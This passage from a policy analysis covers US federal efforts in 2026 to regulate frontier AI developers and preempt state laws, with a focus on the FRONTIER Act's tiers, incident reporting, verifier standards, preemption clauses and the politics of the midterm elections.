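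The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could preempt all three state frontier laws. The draft's wording was much broader than those laws, because it covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Hendrix lists the consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, among the critics of the preemption, and two software trade groups among the draft's supporters. The leaders of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft could not serve as the basis for productive dialogue.

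On 16 June, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that they expected technology companies to use the freeze in court against state laws. Their fear was reasonable because "development" is vague. For instance, a state rule against chatbots that encourage self-harm may force a company to change how it trains its model, and the company could then claim that the rule regulates development.

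### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan revised their proposal over seven weeks and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill drops the three-year freeze and preempts state laws only on matters it regulates. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the states' compute threshold of 10^26 operations but sets different tests for company size.

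| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained or begun to train a frontier model | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large frontier | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published framework, annual compliance audit, registration, quarterly summaries of internal risk |
| Very large frontier | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

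The federal bill's spending test would correct two of the errors caused by state revenue thresholds. The hypothetical laboratory from the discussion of thresholds, which earned $40 million in a year and spent $1.5 billion on research, escapes the heavier state duties. Under the federal bill, it would be a large frontier developer if it had earned more than $10 million over the two previous years. The company with $600 million in annual revenue and a $50 million model far behind the frontier would have only the lighter duties, unless it spent much more on other AI work.

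The Under Secretary of Commerce who would administer the act could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This makes sense if the main problem is that cheaper computing will bring harmless models under the act. But if better training methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them, which would prevent a quick response.

The proposed federal definition of a critical safety incident is wider than California's. A developer would have to report loss of control or unauthorised access to model weights even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have been reportable. Developers would have 72 hours to file a report, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an imminent danger to life. State attorneys general could also choose to receive these reports, but the public would see only anonymised totals.

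The licensed verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate, both for released models and for models used only inside the company. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits could pass with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is $10 billion. Many people would reject that gamble, particularly if the benefits went to customers and everyone else suffered the damage. Verifiers would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody knows how to measure well.

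Penalties for most violations would reach $1 million a day. If the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk, a temporary order could halt a model for up to 45 days. A final order could extend the halt by 90 days at a time, provided a new finding supported each renewal. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

The bill is weaker than SB 53 in other respects. It has no whistleblower section, although the June draft had one. Its ban on misleading statements covers only what a developer knowingly puts in a transparency report, whereas SB 53's covers any materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk from the developer's models.

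Many critics of the June draft welcomed the new version. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", in a collection of endorsements from Rep. Trahan's office (*What They're Saying*). The advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the draft but now supports the bill because its preemption is narrower, according to Rep. Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied and titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

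### The clause that would displace state laws

Section 9 says no state may adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risk;
- outside audits and verification;
- incident reporting.

States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because retaliation against employees is not one of the three areas. New York's registration requirement would probably not survive, because the clause on audits also mentions registration as a condition of developing or releasing a model.

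The word "new" could mean any obligation beyond those in federal law, or only obligations that states create after Congress acts. The second reading would leave SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law in force. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three as targets of the clause, so the sponsors evidently intended to displace them. A court might still give the statute's wording more weight than the summary, and Congress could avoid litigation over the question by deleting "new".

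The bill also leaves unclear whether states could require disclosures about smaller models. The clause covers disclosures about "an AI model" of any size, but the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models. A state that wanted reports on a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations could argue that the clause does not apply. A developer would answer that Congress meant to occupy the whole field of catastrophic AI risk.

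The bill's timing could leave a temporary gap in protection. Section 9 does not delay the preemption, but large developers would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks, and the reporting system could take 180 days to set up. If the bill became law on 1 February 2027, California might be unable to enforce its framework requirement from that day, but the federal requirement would not begin until 1 February 2028. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports the bill, asked for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

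States would still have a role in enforcement under preemption. A state attorney general who had opted in could sue under the federal act, which matters if federal officials are reluctant to sue. But if the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait until the federal case ended. A federal government that wanted to protect a company could therefore delay the state's case by bringing a weak one.

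The sponsors argue that these limits are worth accepting because Congress would replace several modest laws with a stronger one. In Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road", and Trahan says the bill would protect the public without slowing innovation. On paper, the bill does require more than any of the three states. The risk is in later years, because Section 9 has no expiry date. At the December debate, Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", but that criticism applies to the June draft. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from fewer subjects than that draft, but for as long as Congress left it in place.

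### The autumn proposals

Companies asked for national rules more openly after the July break-in. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, less than three weeks after the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. Those positions are compatible if OpenAI expects Congress to act slowly, or if it hopes a stronger California law will become the model for a federal one.

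The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord cannot preempt state law, and nobody can enforce it in court. It could still help a later federal bill, because a company that has promised to hire an outside auditor will find it harder to argue that a compulsory audit is unworkable.

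Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, proposed her own framework for frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only as "a unifying, preemptive statute". Londono bases this on experience with other digital technologies and considers the patchwork of state rules for them costly and self-defeating. The comparison is imperfect because state privacy rules cover far more businesses than the frontier AI laws do.

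### Trahan's floor

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would turn Section 9 into floor preemption, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that it would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

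The table compares the two kinds of preemption, assuming that the federal duties stay as they were in July and that courts read "new" as the sponsors intended.

| State provision | Under the July clause | Under a floor |
|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day deadline for incident reports | Overridden | Overridden, because the federal deadline is 72 hours |
| Illinois's annual compliance audit | Overridden | Uncertain, because the federal audit is about as strict |
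| Framework duties for a company with high revenue but little AI spending | Overridden | Probably stands, because federal law would not require a framework |
| A future state rule requiring incident reports within 24 hours | Barred | Allowed |
| A future state power to block dangerous releases | Probably allowed, unless tied to an audit or approval | Allowed |

A federal floor would preserve less of the current state laws than its supporters might expect, because the federal duties are already stronger on most points. It matters more for what states could do later. If the federal audits were lenient, Illinois could require stricter ones without waiting for Congress. If the Under Secretary raised the thresholds too far, New York could keep covering the companies that the federal law no longer covered.

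A federal floor would leave states free to pass stricter laws, which worries companies that want one rulebook. They would have to comply with a demanding federal law and still track new laws in fifty states. A floor would give them some relief from weaker state rules, but a company that meets the federal standard would usually satisfy those anyway. Broadband Breakfast asks whether CCIA would accept a floor or see it as the same patchwork the industry has now. The group was not among the organisations Trahan quoted in support of the July bill, which offered it more than a floor would.

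Someone would also have to decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal act. This is harder than comparing minimum wages, where $15 is plainly more than $7.25. A state law might set a shorter deadline for incident reports than the federal act, such as 48 hours, but cover fewer kinds of incident. Courts could reach different answers depending on whether they compared the laws clause by clause or as a whole. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by requiring a clause-by-clause comparison, or by letting a state submit its law for approval before it takes effect.

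States could remove much of the current duplication in reporting while keeping their own laws, by using the provisions that let them accept compliance with federal rules. A company could then send one report to the federal government and meet its duties in several states. But a state could later reverse its decision, so this would not give companies the permanence they want.

### The 2026 elections and where the bills stand

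Both sides of the argument spent money on the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a group backed by Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes what it sees as a patchwork of restrictive state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and whose leaders include Brad Carson of ARI. These early sums do not show what either side had spent by November, but they do show that companies with similar products disagree enough about regulation to fund opposing campaigns.

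According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The question combined two issues, so some of these voters may have been angry about a data centre's effect on electricity prices but had no view on safety frameworks. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey earlier in the year, 65 percent of Americans and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

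The new majorities make a floor more likely to pass the House, but they cannot make it law on their own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat agreed, that would require 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Obernolte's support therefore matters beyond his own vote. The bill would also create a federal official with power to write rules for frontier developers, which is hard to reconcile with the light national standard the White House asked for in March.

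The election also increased the chance of more state laws. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships. Fiefia, who won a seat in the Utah Senate, plans to reintroduce his frontier bill in the coming session. Each new law would strengthen companies' argument for preemption and give Democrats in Congress more state protections to defend.

The House referred H.R. 9925 to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees when the bill was introduced in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Neither chamber has passed it. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report from 24 November, says Obernolte still hoped to get the summer's AI bill through the House before the new Congress begins on 3 January. The provisions the report describes, such as $100 million a year for the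 federal AI testing centre, match the June draft better than H.R. 9925. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Politico reported that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Unless Congress acts in the last weeks of December, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January.
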